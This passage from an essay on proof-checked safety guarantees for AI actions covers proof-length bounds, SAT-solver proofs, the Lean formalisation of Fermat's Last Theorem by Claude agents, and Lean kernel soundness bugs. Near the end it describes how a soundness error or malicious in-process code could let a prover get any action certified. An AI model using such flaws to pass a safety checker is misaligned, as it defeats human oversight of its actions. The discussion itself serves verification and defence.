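| n² | 10^22, or about ten billion terabytes |
| n^(log₂ n) | about 10^402 |

A checker could read 100 gigabytes once. Spread over a million actions, that would add 100,000 symbols per action to a safety proof of up to 10 million symbols. The n² length in the second row is already far too long to check, even though it is polynomial. So whether the length stays close to n matters more here than whether Pudlák's conjecture is true, and a polynomial bound alone would not keep the length close to n.

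The S-proof also cannot be much shorter than in the first row, at least for theories to which the near-matching bounds apply. S is part of T, so every S-proof is also a T-proof and Friedman's lower bound applies to it. A monitor that watches one run as it happens also does work that grows with b. The proof is still worth producing because it covers all of the exponentially many possible runs of that size before any of them starts.

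*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only a weak theory and wants to know whether it is worth looking for a contradiction in PA. If the relevant conjectures are right, any proof one can show her rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A checker that takes this route would then also have to read a proof much longer than any run it covers.

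### Assuming that T is consistent

The designer could instead add the consistency of T to the checker's axioms. Each Con_T(n) then follows by substituting n into the general statement, which takes about log n symbols, as Pudlák points out. For n = 10^11, the proof is a line or two long instead of 100 gigabytes. The guarantee also covers runs of any size, because the three-step argument now works for every b. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the theory that assumes T's consistency is not T itself.

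In exchange, the checker relies on an assumption it cannot check. If T were inconsistent, a prover that found a contradiction could produce a valid proof of safety for any action. A more cautious designer could assume only Con_T(10^11), which is just as short to write down and would still be true if the shortest contradiction in T were longer than that.

For some theories the assumption is easy to accept. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* argues that the consistency of PA is a proven theorem by normal mathematical standards. Gerhard Gentzen's proof from the 1930s uses very elementary methods apart from one principle, that a computable sequence of ordinals (numbers that continue the counting order past infinity) cannot decrease forever. Anyone who rejects all the known proofs must also reject a good deal of ordinary mathematics. If someone found a contradiction in PA, mathematicians would most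 likely study it and adopt other axioms, but that would be too late for a checker that had already approved something by relying on PA's consistency. For ZF, the evidence is largely that nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of use.

Consistency is enough to trust a theory's proofs only when they prove universal statements. A consistent theory can prove that a program eventually stops when it actually runs forever. For example, if PA is consistent, then so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", and this theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. Trusting a proof in T that "after a fault, the machine always returns to a safe state", with no deadline, therefore requires more than knowing that T is consistent. Adding a deadline makes the claim universal, because one can then test each case mechanically.

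Gödel's theorem prevents PA from proving its own consistency by an argument whose cases all draw on one finite set of axioms. Artemov (2025) argues in *Non-Compact Proofs* that the theorem does not rule out a proof whose cases draw on more and more of PA's axioms, and that PA can formalise such a proof. This would make it less mysterious how reasoning within PA could justify trust in PA, but it concerns a theory's proof of its own consistency, whereas the checker needs to establish the consistency of a stronger theory.

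### Slow consistency

Short proofs are enough to certify some strengthenings of a theory. Pavel Hrubeš showed that a theory S with finitely many axioms can have polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S plus a new axiom, even when that axiom is a true statement that some much stronger theory can't prove. His axiom is a self-referential statement designed for this purpose. Freund and Pakhomov found a more natural example in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017).

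PA allows proofs by induction about properties of any logical complexity. Let PA_x be the fragment that allows induction only up to complexity x. PA is consistent if and only if every such fragment is. A certain function F grows so fast that PA can't prove that the computation of F(x) ends for every x. The *slow consistency* of PA is the statement that PA_x is consistent whenever the computation of F(x) ends. The computation does always end, and slow consistency and ordinary consistency are both true. But PA can't prove slow consistency, and even with slow consistency as an axiom it can't prove ordinary consistency. PA with slow consistency is therefore stronger than PA and weaker than PA with ordinary consistency.

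Freund and Pakhomov prove that PA can establish the finite consistency of this stronger theory, up to any length n, with proofs of length polynomial in n. They first show, in a theory weaker than PA, that if the computation of F(n) ends, the stronger theory has no contradiction of length n or less. PA then has to prove that this computation ends for the particular n. The proof can't go through the computation step by step, because F(n) is far too large, but a construction of Gentzen's gives a proof of polynomial length.

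A checker that trusts only PA could therefore accept bounded safety guarantees from a prover that also uses slow consistency. The prover may add slow reflection, a related principle that lets it prove that certain computations always end, which PA can't prove. But the method fails for ordinary consistency, and Freund and Pakhomov point out that it cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture. Repeatedly adding slow consistency would reach ordinary consistency only after infinitely many rounds.

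When such certificates exist, they can be combined. Pudlák shows that if R proves the finite consistency of S in polynomial length, and S does the same for T, then R does so for T. The polynomials compose, so two steps that each squared the length would together raise it to the fourth power.

### Ordinary theorems

Logicians constructed most of the statements with very long proofs to serve as examples. In 1998 Pudlák wrote that researchers could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak proof systems. They wanted to show, for instance, that the four-colour theorem, whose known proofs are all long, has no short proof in ZF, but this goal seemed very distant.

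Speed-up does occur between theories that people have other reasons to use. Von Neumann–Gödel–Bernays set theory (NGB) extends ZF with classes, collections too large to be sets. It proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZF with the axiom of choice. Write t(n) for a tower of n twos, so that t(3) is 2^(2^2) = 16 and t(5) has 19,729 digits. NGB proves that ZF has no contradiction of length up to t(n) in a proof whose length grows roughly as n², while every ZF-proof of the same statement has at least some fixed power of t(n) symbols. A designer who chose ZF for the checker because NGB proves nothing new about sets would lose some very short proofs.

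Even the wording of the axioms can affect proof length. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (2026) studies the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, and the elementary algebra of the real numbers. An algorithm can decide every statement in either theory, so no speed-up can exceed all computable functions. But in both theories, proofs from general axiom schemas can be up to double-exponentially shorter than proofs from a more explicit list of axioms. The schemas and the list have the same consequences, so a designer can adopt the schemas without trusting anything new.

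More axioms do not always give shorter proofs. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* reports on work by Caldon and Ignjatović about primitive recursive arithmetic, a very conservative theory of computation on whole numbers. Adding a modest further kind of induction to this theory shortens some proofs super-exponentially, but moving to richer theories that also cover sets of numbers brings no significant further gain.

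In *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026) found a sharp contrast of this kind in combinatorics. Ramsey's theorem states that if every pair of whole numbers is coloured red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The theorem splits into two principles. A colouring is stable if, for each number, all but finitely many of the pairs that contain it have the same colour.

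- The cohesive principle: every colouring becomes stable when restricted to some infinite set.
- The stable principle: every stable colouring has an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour.

Kołodziejczyk and Sun separately add the cohesive principle and the stable principle to RCA₀*, a weak base theory that allows induction only for very simple properties. Neither principle makes any new universal statement provable, so neither lets the prover prove new safety claims. But the cohesive principle shortens the proofs of some universal statements by a tower of exponentials. The stable principle shortens such proofs at most polynomially, and a polynomial-time procedure can remove it from any such proof.

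Finite combinatorics explains much of the difference. Guaranteeing m numbers whose pairs all have the same colour requires a starting set whose size is roughly exponential in m. A principle that implies this fact gives the base theory a quick way to reach exponentially larger numbers, and repeating the step produces the tower. Ramsey's theorem also implies that every partial order on the whole numbers has an infinite set in which either every two elements are comparable or no two are. The finite version of this principle needs starting sets of only polynomial size, and Kowalik had shown earlier that the principle gives at most a polynomial speed-up. The stable principle provides somewhat larger numbers than the base theory alone, but not large enough to make proofs drastically shorter.

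A prover could therefore use the stable principle freely and let a program translate the result for a checker that uses only the base theory. With the cohesive principle, the translation can be far too long to write. This may not happen for a useful safety claim, because logicians chose the universal statements behind the speed-up to demonstrate it.

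## Proofs by exhaustive case checking and lower bounds on their length

The first proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem fills almost 200 terabytes, though nobody designed the theorem to have a long proof. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, produced it by having computers check every case. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had offered $100 to whoever settled whether the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains such a triple. The theorem is that 7,824 is the largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be divided this way.

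The positive half has a short proof that lists which part each number goes into, and a computer can check it in a second. The negative half is a claim about every possible division, of which there are 2^7825, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues proved the negative half with SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula.

1. They wrote the problem as a formula. The variable x_i is true if the number i goes into the first part. Each triple (a, b, c) contributes two clauses, (x_a ∨ x_b ∨ x_c) and (¬x_a ∨ ¬x_b ∨ ¬x_c). A clause is a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold, so together the two prevent the whole triple from landing in one part.
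2. They removed every triple containing a number that occurs in no other triple, since one can always place that number last and break up the triple. Repeating this left 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. The two parts are interchangeable, so they also put 2,520, the number in the most triples, into the first part.
3. A program chose a number, considered both places for it, and went on splitting until it had a million cases. Each case fixes the places of between 12 and 49 numbers.
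4. The program split each case again, into billions of smaller ones altogether, and a solver refuted these and recorded the clauses it derived.
5. A separate proof shows that the million cases cover every possibility.

Splitting took 21,900 hours of processor time and solving took 13,200, a total of about four years. The work finished in two days on 800 cores. Heule and colleagues estimated that the total would have been 300,000 hours with the program's standard rule for choosing the next number.

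The proof still took up 14 terabytes after compression, which was too much to share, so the published file lists only the cases and takes up 68 gigabytes. Checking the theorem requires regenerating the proof from this file, which takes about 13,000 hours, and then verifying it, which takes another 16,000 hours. Checking the Busy Beaver proof also requires rerunning the search.

The checking time is the discouraging figure for a safety scheme. Finding this proof took only about twice as long as checking it, because the checker has to go through much the same deductions as the solver. By contrast, finding proofs for Necula and Lee's packet filters took thousands of times as long as checking them.

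### Schur Number Five

The ratio was worse in the next large proof of this kind. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that 160 is the largest n for which the numbers 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no equation a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. With two colours the largest n is 4, and the proof is one line of forced moves. If 1 is red, then 2 is blue because 1 + 1 = 2, 4 is red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 is blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can be neither red, because 1 + 4 = 5, nor blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

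| | Pythagorean triples | Schur Number Five |
|---|---|---|
| Cases after the first split | 1,000,000 | 10,330,615 |
| Finding the proof (processor years) | 4 | 14 |
| Compressed proof | 14 terabytes | 880 terabytes |
| Compressed proof in the explicit format | – | 2,180 terabytes |
| Converting to the explicit format (processor years) | – | 20.5 |
| Checking (processor years) | 1.8 | 15.6 |

Heule wanted a checker that had been formally proved correct in the theorem prover ACL2. That checker needed a more explicit proof format, which gives the reasons for each step so that the checker doesn't have to search for them. Converting the proof to this format made it two and a half times as long and took longer than finding it had. Heule considers the overhead reasonable and argues that highly trustworthy checkers can now validate any result from a SAT solver. The overhead seems reasonable for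 a century-old mathematical problem, but similar overhead would be impractical for a checker that has to approve actions continuously.

The formal checking did not cover the translation of the mathematical question into a formula, which took about a dozen lines of C. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) says that one has to trust the encoding, the program that implements it and the checker, and that no formal guarantee is possible for the encoding itself. Independent checks can still catch mistakes in the implementation. For a recent graph search, *Erdős-Gyárfás Balanced Five-Colorings* (2026) describes a second, independent encoder that rebuilds the clauses from their definitions, although the programs that check the encoding have no correctness proof of their own. A reader can compare a dozen lines of C with "a + b = c", but it would be far harder to compare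 the specification of a safe action with what people meant by it.

A variant of Schur's problem shows why people go to this trouble to prove that no colouring exists. This weak version counts only equations a + b = c in which a and b differ. Heule reported a conjecture from the 1950s that five colours then suffice up to 196 and no further. For some seventy years nobody found a better colouring, but *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gave one up to 207, which refutes the conjecture. The proof is five lists of numbers. A checker confirms that the lists cover every number from 1 to 207 exactly once and that none of 10,609 sums has all its numbers in one list.

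### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

A cleverer prover might have found a much shorter proof of the Pythagorean theorem, depending on what the checker accepts as a proof. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow define a *propositional proof system* very broadly, as any checker that runs in polynomial time, accepts at least one text as a proof of each tautology, and accepts no proof of anything else. Joosten also uses this definition. A tautology is a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" that is true whatever values its variables take. A *refutation* of a formula is a proof that no values satisfy it, or equivalently that its negation is a tautology.

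Resolution is the simplest system in wide use. Its only rule is

from (x ∨ A) and (¬x ∨ B), infer (A ∨ B),

where A and B stand for any further alternatives. If x is false, A must hold, and if x is true, B must hold. A refutation ends with the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so cannot hold.

The standard test for such a system is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons cannot occupy n holes without two of them sharing one. Let p12 mean that pigeon 1 is in hole 2, and so on. For three pigeons and two holes, the formula to refute has nine clauses:

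- every pigeon has a hole: (p11 ∨ p12), (p21 ∨ p22), (p31 ∨ p32);
- no two pigeons share hole 1: (¬p11 ∨ ¬p21), (¬p11 ∨ ¬p31), (¬p21 ∨ ¬p31);
- no two pigeons share hole 2: (¬p12 ∨ ¬p22), (¬p12 ∨ ¬p32), (¬p22 ∨ ¬p32).

Resolution refutes the formula in ten steps. It first combines (p11 ∨ p12) with (¬p11 ∨ ¬p21) to derive (p12 ∨ ¬p21). Combining this with (p21 ∨ p22) gives (p12 ∨ p22), so pigeon 1 or pigeon 2 is in hole 2. Two more steps, using (¬p12 ∨ ¬p32) and (¬p22 ∨ ¬p32), give ¬p32, so pigeon 3 is not in hole 2. Four similar steps give ¬p31, so pigeon 3 is not in hole 1 either. The last two steps combine ¬p31 and ¬p32 with (p31 ∨ p32), which requires pigeon 3 to be in a hole, and derive the empty clause.

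Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formula become exponentially long. For n holes, the formula has only about n³/2 clauses, but every resolution refutation has at least c^n clauses, for some constant c greater than 1 and all large enough n. Refutations can remain long even when extra pigeons make the contradiction more obvious. *Efficient adversaries* (Khaniki, Pich and Sokolov, 2026) treats a version with 2^(n^(1/5)) pigeons in which the refutations are still exponentially long in n^(1/4).

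Haken's bound applies to every prover that uses only resolution, however intelligent it is. Most SAT solvers derive their clauses by resolution, and a solver that uses nothing else takes exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas, whichever variables it splits on.

### Definitions that shorten proofs

Extended resolution adds a second rule, which lets the prover introduce a new variable x as an abbreviation for "a and b" by adding the clauses (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (¬x ∨ a) and (¬x ∨ b). These clauses have no new consequences for the old variables, but Cook showed in 1976 that the pigeonhole principle has polynomial-size proofs that use such abbreviations.

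His proof gets rid of one pigeon and one hole at a time. With three pigeons and two holes, remove pigeon 3 and hole 2, and send any pigeon that was in hole 2 to the hole where pigeon 3 was. The new variables are

q1 = p11 ∨ (p12 ∧ p31) and q2 = p21 ∨ (p22 ∧ p31),

where q1 means that pigeon 1 is in hole 1 after the move. A few resolution steps show that both pigeons still have a hole and that they still don't share one. But only one hole is left, which is a contradiction. For n holes each round takes on the order of n³ steps, and n − 1 rounds bring the problem down to two pigeons and one hole, so the whole proof takes on the order of n⁴ steps.

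The proof format used for the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem allows definitions of new variables. Heule and colleagues note that the format is as strong as extended resolution, up to a polynomial difference in proof length, and that a program can check a proof in time cubic in its length. Haken's lower bound for resolution therefore doesn't apply to the 200-terabyte proof, even though most of it records ordinary resolution reasoning by a solver. A few good definitions might make the proof drastically shorter, though nobody knows which. Heule and colleagues ask whether a proof that people could read exists. They also consider the possibility that, for divisions into k parts, every k has only enormous proofs like theirs, which grow so quickly with k that ordinary set theory cannot prove the general statement.

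### The Cook–Reckhow theorem

Definitions can shorten proofs greatly, so some further rule might give every tautology a short proof. Cook and Reckhow proved that a proof system with polynomial-size proofs of every tautology exists if and only if NP = coNP.

Suppose such a system exists. Its proofs are short certificates that a formula is a tautology, so recognising tautologies is in NP. Every coNP question translates quickly into a question of whether some formula is a tautology, so all of coNP lies in NP and the two classes are equal. Conversely, suppose NP = coNP. Then tautologies have short certificates, which may look nothing like logical reasoning, and the procedure that checks them is a proof system under the broad definition.

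Researchers expect that NP and coNP differ, but have not yet proved it. Instead, they have tried to prove lower bounds for stronger and stronger proof systems, hoping to eventually learn how to prove them for all systems.

### Where lower bounds run out

Most of this work concerns Frege systems, which use the kind of rules found in logic textbooks. Each line of an unrestricted Frege proof can be any formula, and restricting the lines gives weaker systems. In constant-depth Frege, the lines have a fixed number of alternating layers of "and" and "or". Miklós Ajtai proved in 1988 that the pigeonhole principle has no polynomial-size proofs in constant-depth Frege, a result that *AC^0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove that Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds are Hard* (2025) places among the first successes of Cook and Reckhow's programme.

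The next step is to let the lines count modulo a prime, for example to state that an odd number of certain variables are true. Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky had proved lower bounds for circuits of this kind by 1987, but for almost forty years nobody could do the same for proofs. In September 2026 Braun (2026), in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, proved the first exponential bound for unrestricted resolution over parities, where each alternative in a clause states that some sum of variables is odd or even. The formula is a pigeonhole principle in which each pigeon names its hole by a label of ℓ bits, so that there are n = 2^ℓ holes. For ℓ of at least 32, every refutation has more than

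exp(n / (32768 ℓ²))

lines, and Lean has checked the proof.

Braun assumes that a short refutation exists and replaces each of its lines with a low-degree polynomial. The replacements are not always faithful to the original lines, so Braun multiplies everything by a single polynomial f, chosen to make the errors disappear. This would give a low-degree derivation of f from the pigeonhole axioms, but Braun shows in another part of the argument that no such derivation exists.

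Pang (2026), in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials*, turned this method into a general tool. A formula with n variables needs long proofs in constant-depth Frege with counting modulo a prime if refuting it in the polynomial calculus, a proof system that derives polynomial equations, requires a degree very close to n/2. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, showed that certain random formulas meet this condition for lines of depth 2. The condition is stricter for depth 3 and above. No known formula of polynomial size meets it there, and Conneryd proves that these random formulas don't.

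| Proof system | Superpolynomial lower bound |
|---|---|
| Resolution | since 1985 |
| Constant-depth Frege | since 1988 |
| Resolution over parities | since September 2026 |
| Frege with counting modulo a prime, depth 2 | since October 2026 |
| Frege with counting modulo a prime, depth 3 or more | none known |
| Unrestricted Frege | none known |
| Extended resolution | none known |

Partial results exist for Frege with larger lines. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues, 2026) proves superpolynomial lower bounds on proof length when the lines have limited size and the prover must derive a line again each time it uses that line.

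The lower part of the table may soon be filled. Braun, Pang and Conneryd all worked with AI models, and Conneryd credits two OpenAI models with most of the ideas for the proofs. But known methods may not reach the strongest systems. Khaniki and colleagues describe lower bounds as a game in which a prover walks backwards through a proof and questions an adversary, who claims to have a counterexample. To prove a lower bound, one need only show that no short proof can catch the adversary in a contradiction. For several major bounds, including the one for constant-depth Frege, they show that an efficient program can play the adversary. They then consider Extended Frege, which is as strong as extended resolution, and formulas which state that small circuits cannot solve the satisfiability problem. Under a further assumption about what Extended Frege can prove, an efficient adversary for these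 formulas would yield a fast way to tell satisfiable formulas from those with short refutations. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, so a lower bound for these formulas probably needs a less constructive argument.

The breakthroughs of autumn 2026 in neighbouring fields do not fill the gap either. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that it concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a polynomial called the permanent. According to Khaniki and colleagues, lower bounds for one algebraic proof system would imply VP ≠ VNP, but this doesn't mean that VP ≠ VNP implies such bounds. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis produced a faster algorithm for formulas with three alternatives per clause, like the Pythagorean one. But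 Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version is faster than brute force only above 10^10000 variables, and the Pythagorean formula has 3,745.

### Lower bounds and safety claims

One of these bounds can apply to a safety claim without anyone intending it. Suppose a factory lets a machine run only while it holds one of 100 tokens, so that no more than 100 machines run at once. Proving that this limit holds means proving that 101 machines can't each hold a different token, which is the pigeonhole principle with 100 holes.

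If the checker accepts only resolution proofs, proof length grows exponentially with the number of tokens, and a more capable prover cannot change that. Letting the proof define new variables reduces it to on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, steps. If the checker can also add up inequalities, and the specification directly includes the rule that each token has at most one holder, the proof is a short sum. The 101 machines hold at least 101 tokens, and the 100 tokens have at most 100 holders, so 101 ≤ 100, a contradiction. Supporting this arithmetic makes the checker slightly more complicated and the proof almost trivial, much as a stronger theory can shorten proofs in arithmetic.

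Hardware provides a less artificial example. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) proves that resolution and constant-depth Frege both need long proofs that (xy)z = x(yz) for circuits that multiply numbers bit by bit. In arithmetic, a single proof by induction covers all whole numbers, so an engineer would then need only a separate proof that the circuit multiplies correctly.

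Every proof system with known lower bounds has its own hard formulas, which need not be hard for another system. Khaniki and colleagues mention Sum-of-Squares, an algebraic system that has short proofs of the pigeonhole principle but not of certain statements about circuits. A designer who knew which claims would come up could choose the checker's rules to suit them. Verifiers for neural networks face a similar explosion of cases, but that alone doesn't mean a particular network's safety claim belongs to a hard family of formulas.

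Many of the bounds also give little information about proofs of practical size. Haken's theorem describes how proof length grows, so without its constant it gives no specific bound for 100 tokens. Braun's bound has explicit constants, but the smallest case it covers, ℓ = 32, is a formula with about 4 × 10^28 clauses, which is too many to write down. Refuting that formula takes more than e^128 lines, or about 4 × 10^55. Braun did not try to optimise the constants, and smaller cases may well be hard too.

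When a prover fails to produce a proof, a different proof can sometimes show whether the operator needs a better prover or a more permissive checker. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) shows that for a large class of formulas, the statement "this formula has no short resolution refutation" has a constant-depth Frege proof whose length is only slightly more than polynomial. A prover that can't supply a short resolution refutation could then supply a proof that none exists, provided the checker accepts constant-depth Frege proofs for that purpose.

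## The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the programs that checked it

Some very long proofs, such as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, are not lists of cases. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, relied on much earlier work and took experts months to check. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote the argument in Lean so that a program could check every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines.

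The proof is by contradiction. A solution of Fermat's equation would give an elliptic curve, a curve with a particular kind of cubic equation. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a function with many symmetries. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that there is a modular form of a much simpler kind, but no form of that kind exists. Claude followed a published exposition of this argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and proved the deep theorems it uses only in the special cases the argument needs.

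### How the agents wrote it

Dozens of Claude agents worked on the proof in parallel. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. In its announcement, Anthropic attributes the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng built with colleagues at Columbia University.

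Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. Each entry, called a card, holds one statement and, once an agent has found it, the proof. An agent working on a card can rely on the statements of other cards, called the card's children, before anyone has proved them. Because the agent needs only those statements, many agents can work at once and Lean has less to compile each time. Agents can also search the cards in plain language. DAPLab, a Columbia lab behind the platform, points out that this lets them reuse a result instead of proving it again.

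A false lemma can't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean won't accept a proof of it, but agents can waste days trying to prove it. Other agents therefore usually checked each statement before work on it began. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a lemma that turned out to be false. Another agent had found the counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Reviews like these would reduce the work needed to produce safety proofs, but wouldn't make the accepted proofs any more reliable.

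The agents were bad at predicting how long each step would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for a theorem of Barry Mazur's, and they finished it that evening. They had rated another step at "weeks", and it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. One agent made the opposite mistake and rated a lemma at "days", before another noticed that it depended on Ribet's theorem, which the project rated at months. If an AI must wait for a proof before it acts, the length of the wait may be hard to predict.

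The run used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes. That is about 460 per line of the finished proof and 203,000 per theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, or about $10 per theorem.

### From 29,511 proofs to one theorem

When the last card closed on the evening of 17 August, no program had yet checked the proof as a whole. Prove2Me had checked each card only against the statements of its children. If card A's proof relies on card B and card B's proof relies on card A, each proof passes its own check, but together they prove nothing. The two $60 payments had the same problem, since each proof was correct but the account still ended below zero.

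The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, and a day later it built them as a single Lean project. This build rules out circular arguments, because each file can use only files that Lean has already compiled. It also fails if any proof has a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", or if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond the standard three used by Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Together with Lean's built-in rules, those axioms form a theory stronger than ZF, so a checker that accepted only proofs in Peano arithmetic would reject this proof, even if the theorem also has a proof in Peano arithmetic.

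Building a Lean project involves more than checking its proofs. Lean's *kernel*, the part that decides whether a proof is correct, reads fully explicit proofs. People and AI models usually write tactics instead, which are instructions such as "simplify this expression" or "settle this by linear arithmetic". During a build, Lean runs the tactics, which search for the missing steps and produce an explicit proof, and the kernel then checks the result. A Lean file can also contain programs that run in the same process as the kernel, and a malicious one could interfere with the kernel. Replaying the proof removes this risk because a fresh run of the kernel checks the finished explicit proof from the start, without running any code that came with it.

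The team replayed the proof with comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean. The user supplies a short reference file containing the statement to prove. Comparator confirms that the project proves exactly that statement and uses no other axioms, then replays the whole proof. Lean's *Comparator* lists a second kernel, nanoda, as an optional extra. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda independently in another programming language, Rust. The Anthropic team also ran nanoda, with small patches that made it faster without changing its rules, and it accepted every part of the proof.

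### What people had to read

According to the project's documentation, nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics. But a reader who wants to know what the theorem states needs only its one-line statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it, which concern whole numbers, addition and powers. For the proof, Claude also had to define modular curves, Hecke algebras and many other advanced objects. If one of those definitions were wrong, some lemma would not mean what its name suggests, but the final theorem would still be true because its statement mentions none of these objects.

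Anyone who wants to use an intermediate theorem has more to read, because the results named after Ribet, Mazur and Wiles are restricted versions. The documentation warns against citing any of them as the general theorem.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that people can read and reuse. The Next Web reports that he compiled Claude's code, ran the standard checking tool himself and then looked for signs of cheating. He asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He then read the roughly 100 lines it found, which defined a tactic that Claude's agents had used for convenience. He concluded that a trick was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly develops the mathematics the theorem needs.

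### Length and checking cost

A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 cores with 512 GiB of memory, which is about 563 core-hours, or a little over three weeks on a single core with enough memory. Regenerating and verifying the proof about Pythagorean triples takes about fifty times as many core-hours. The 563 core-hours include the tactics' searches as well as the kernel's work, so they don't measure how much computation a replay takes. Some of those searches need a lot of computation, and about 11,700 files set their own limits on it, in some cases 2,000 times Lean's default.

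The tokens used to write the proof cost an estimated $300,000, about ten thousand times the $28 cost of one build at an assumed price of five cents per core-hour. For the Pythagorean triples the ratio was only about two to one, because the checker had to retrace the solver's search. Claude's agents left most of their abandoned ideas out of the proof, so checking it doesn't repeat that work.

The proof is also much longer than it needs to be. The agents proved each card in isolation, so they often wrote the same thing again. About 40 per cent of the theorem statements also appear word for word in at least one other file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Verbatim copies account for about a fifth of all the lines (around 2.6 million). Removing them would be routine, and a better argument might shorten the proof far more. Buzzard's project follows a more modern route that avoids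 Ribet's theorem altogether, though it isn't finished and for now assumes some results from the 1980s.

The proof's length explains only part of the time needed to check it. Claude's proof has about six times as many lines as Mathlib, but Buzzard found that it takes nearly twenty times as long to compile, so its average line takes more than three times as long as an average line of Mathlib.

Keeping the proof usable also takes work. When the team moved it from version 4.30 of Lean to version 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs. A tactic that found a step in the old version may fail to find it in the new one. An operator with a large stock of reusable safety proofs would face similar repairs at each upgrade. Storing the explicit proofs should avoid most of these repairs, because checking an explicit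 proof doesn't require running any tactics.

Other machine-written proofs of 2026 differ widely in scale. Vinogradov's three primes theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In a small experiment at Anthropic, agents formalised it through Prove2Me in three days, using three personal subscriptions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI published ten new results, each with a Lean proof, in a 249-page document. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about a third longer than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP is less than a hundredth as long as the Fermat proof.

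Mathematicians have already changed how they publish as a result. In September the blog Computational Complexity described researchers using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people could follow. One of them, Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### When a checker accepts a false proof

A *soundness error* is a flaw that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such error can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In a safety scheme, a prover could use one to certify any action. Researchers found several soundness errors in Lean in the summer of 2026, many with the help of AI.

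The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces much of the Lean developers' account of what had happened. Lean's kernel left out a check on certain definitions of data types. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one, and the disproof took advantage of both flaws. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small example and reported the problem, and the developers had a fix an hour later. A fix for nanoda's flaw, which Jeremy Chen had reported separately, was already a week old.

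Comparator offered no protection, because it replays proofs through the same kernel. Lean (2026) acknowledged this in the notes to that day's release and urged people who deal with possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

Six days earlier, Lean had released a fix for an error that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Only a program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that error, so comparator was a sufficient defence. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more errors, two in the kernel and one in the memory management underneath it. Lean released fixes for these on 21 August, four days after the Fermat run ended.

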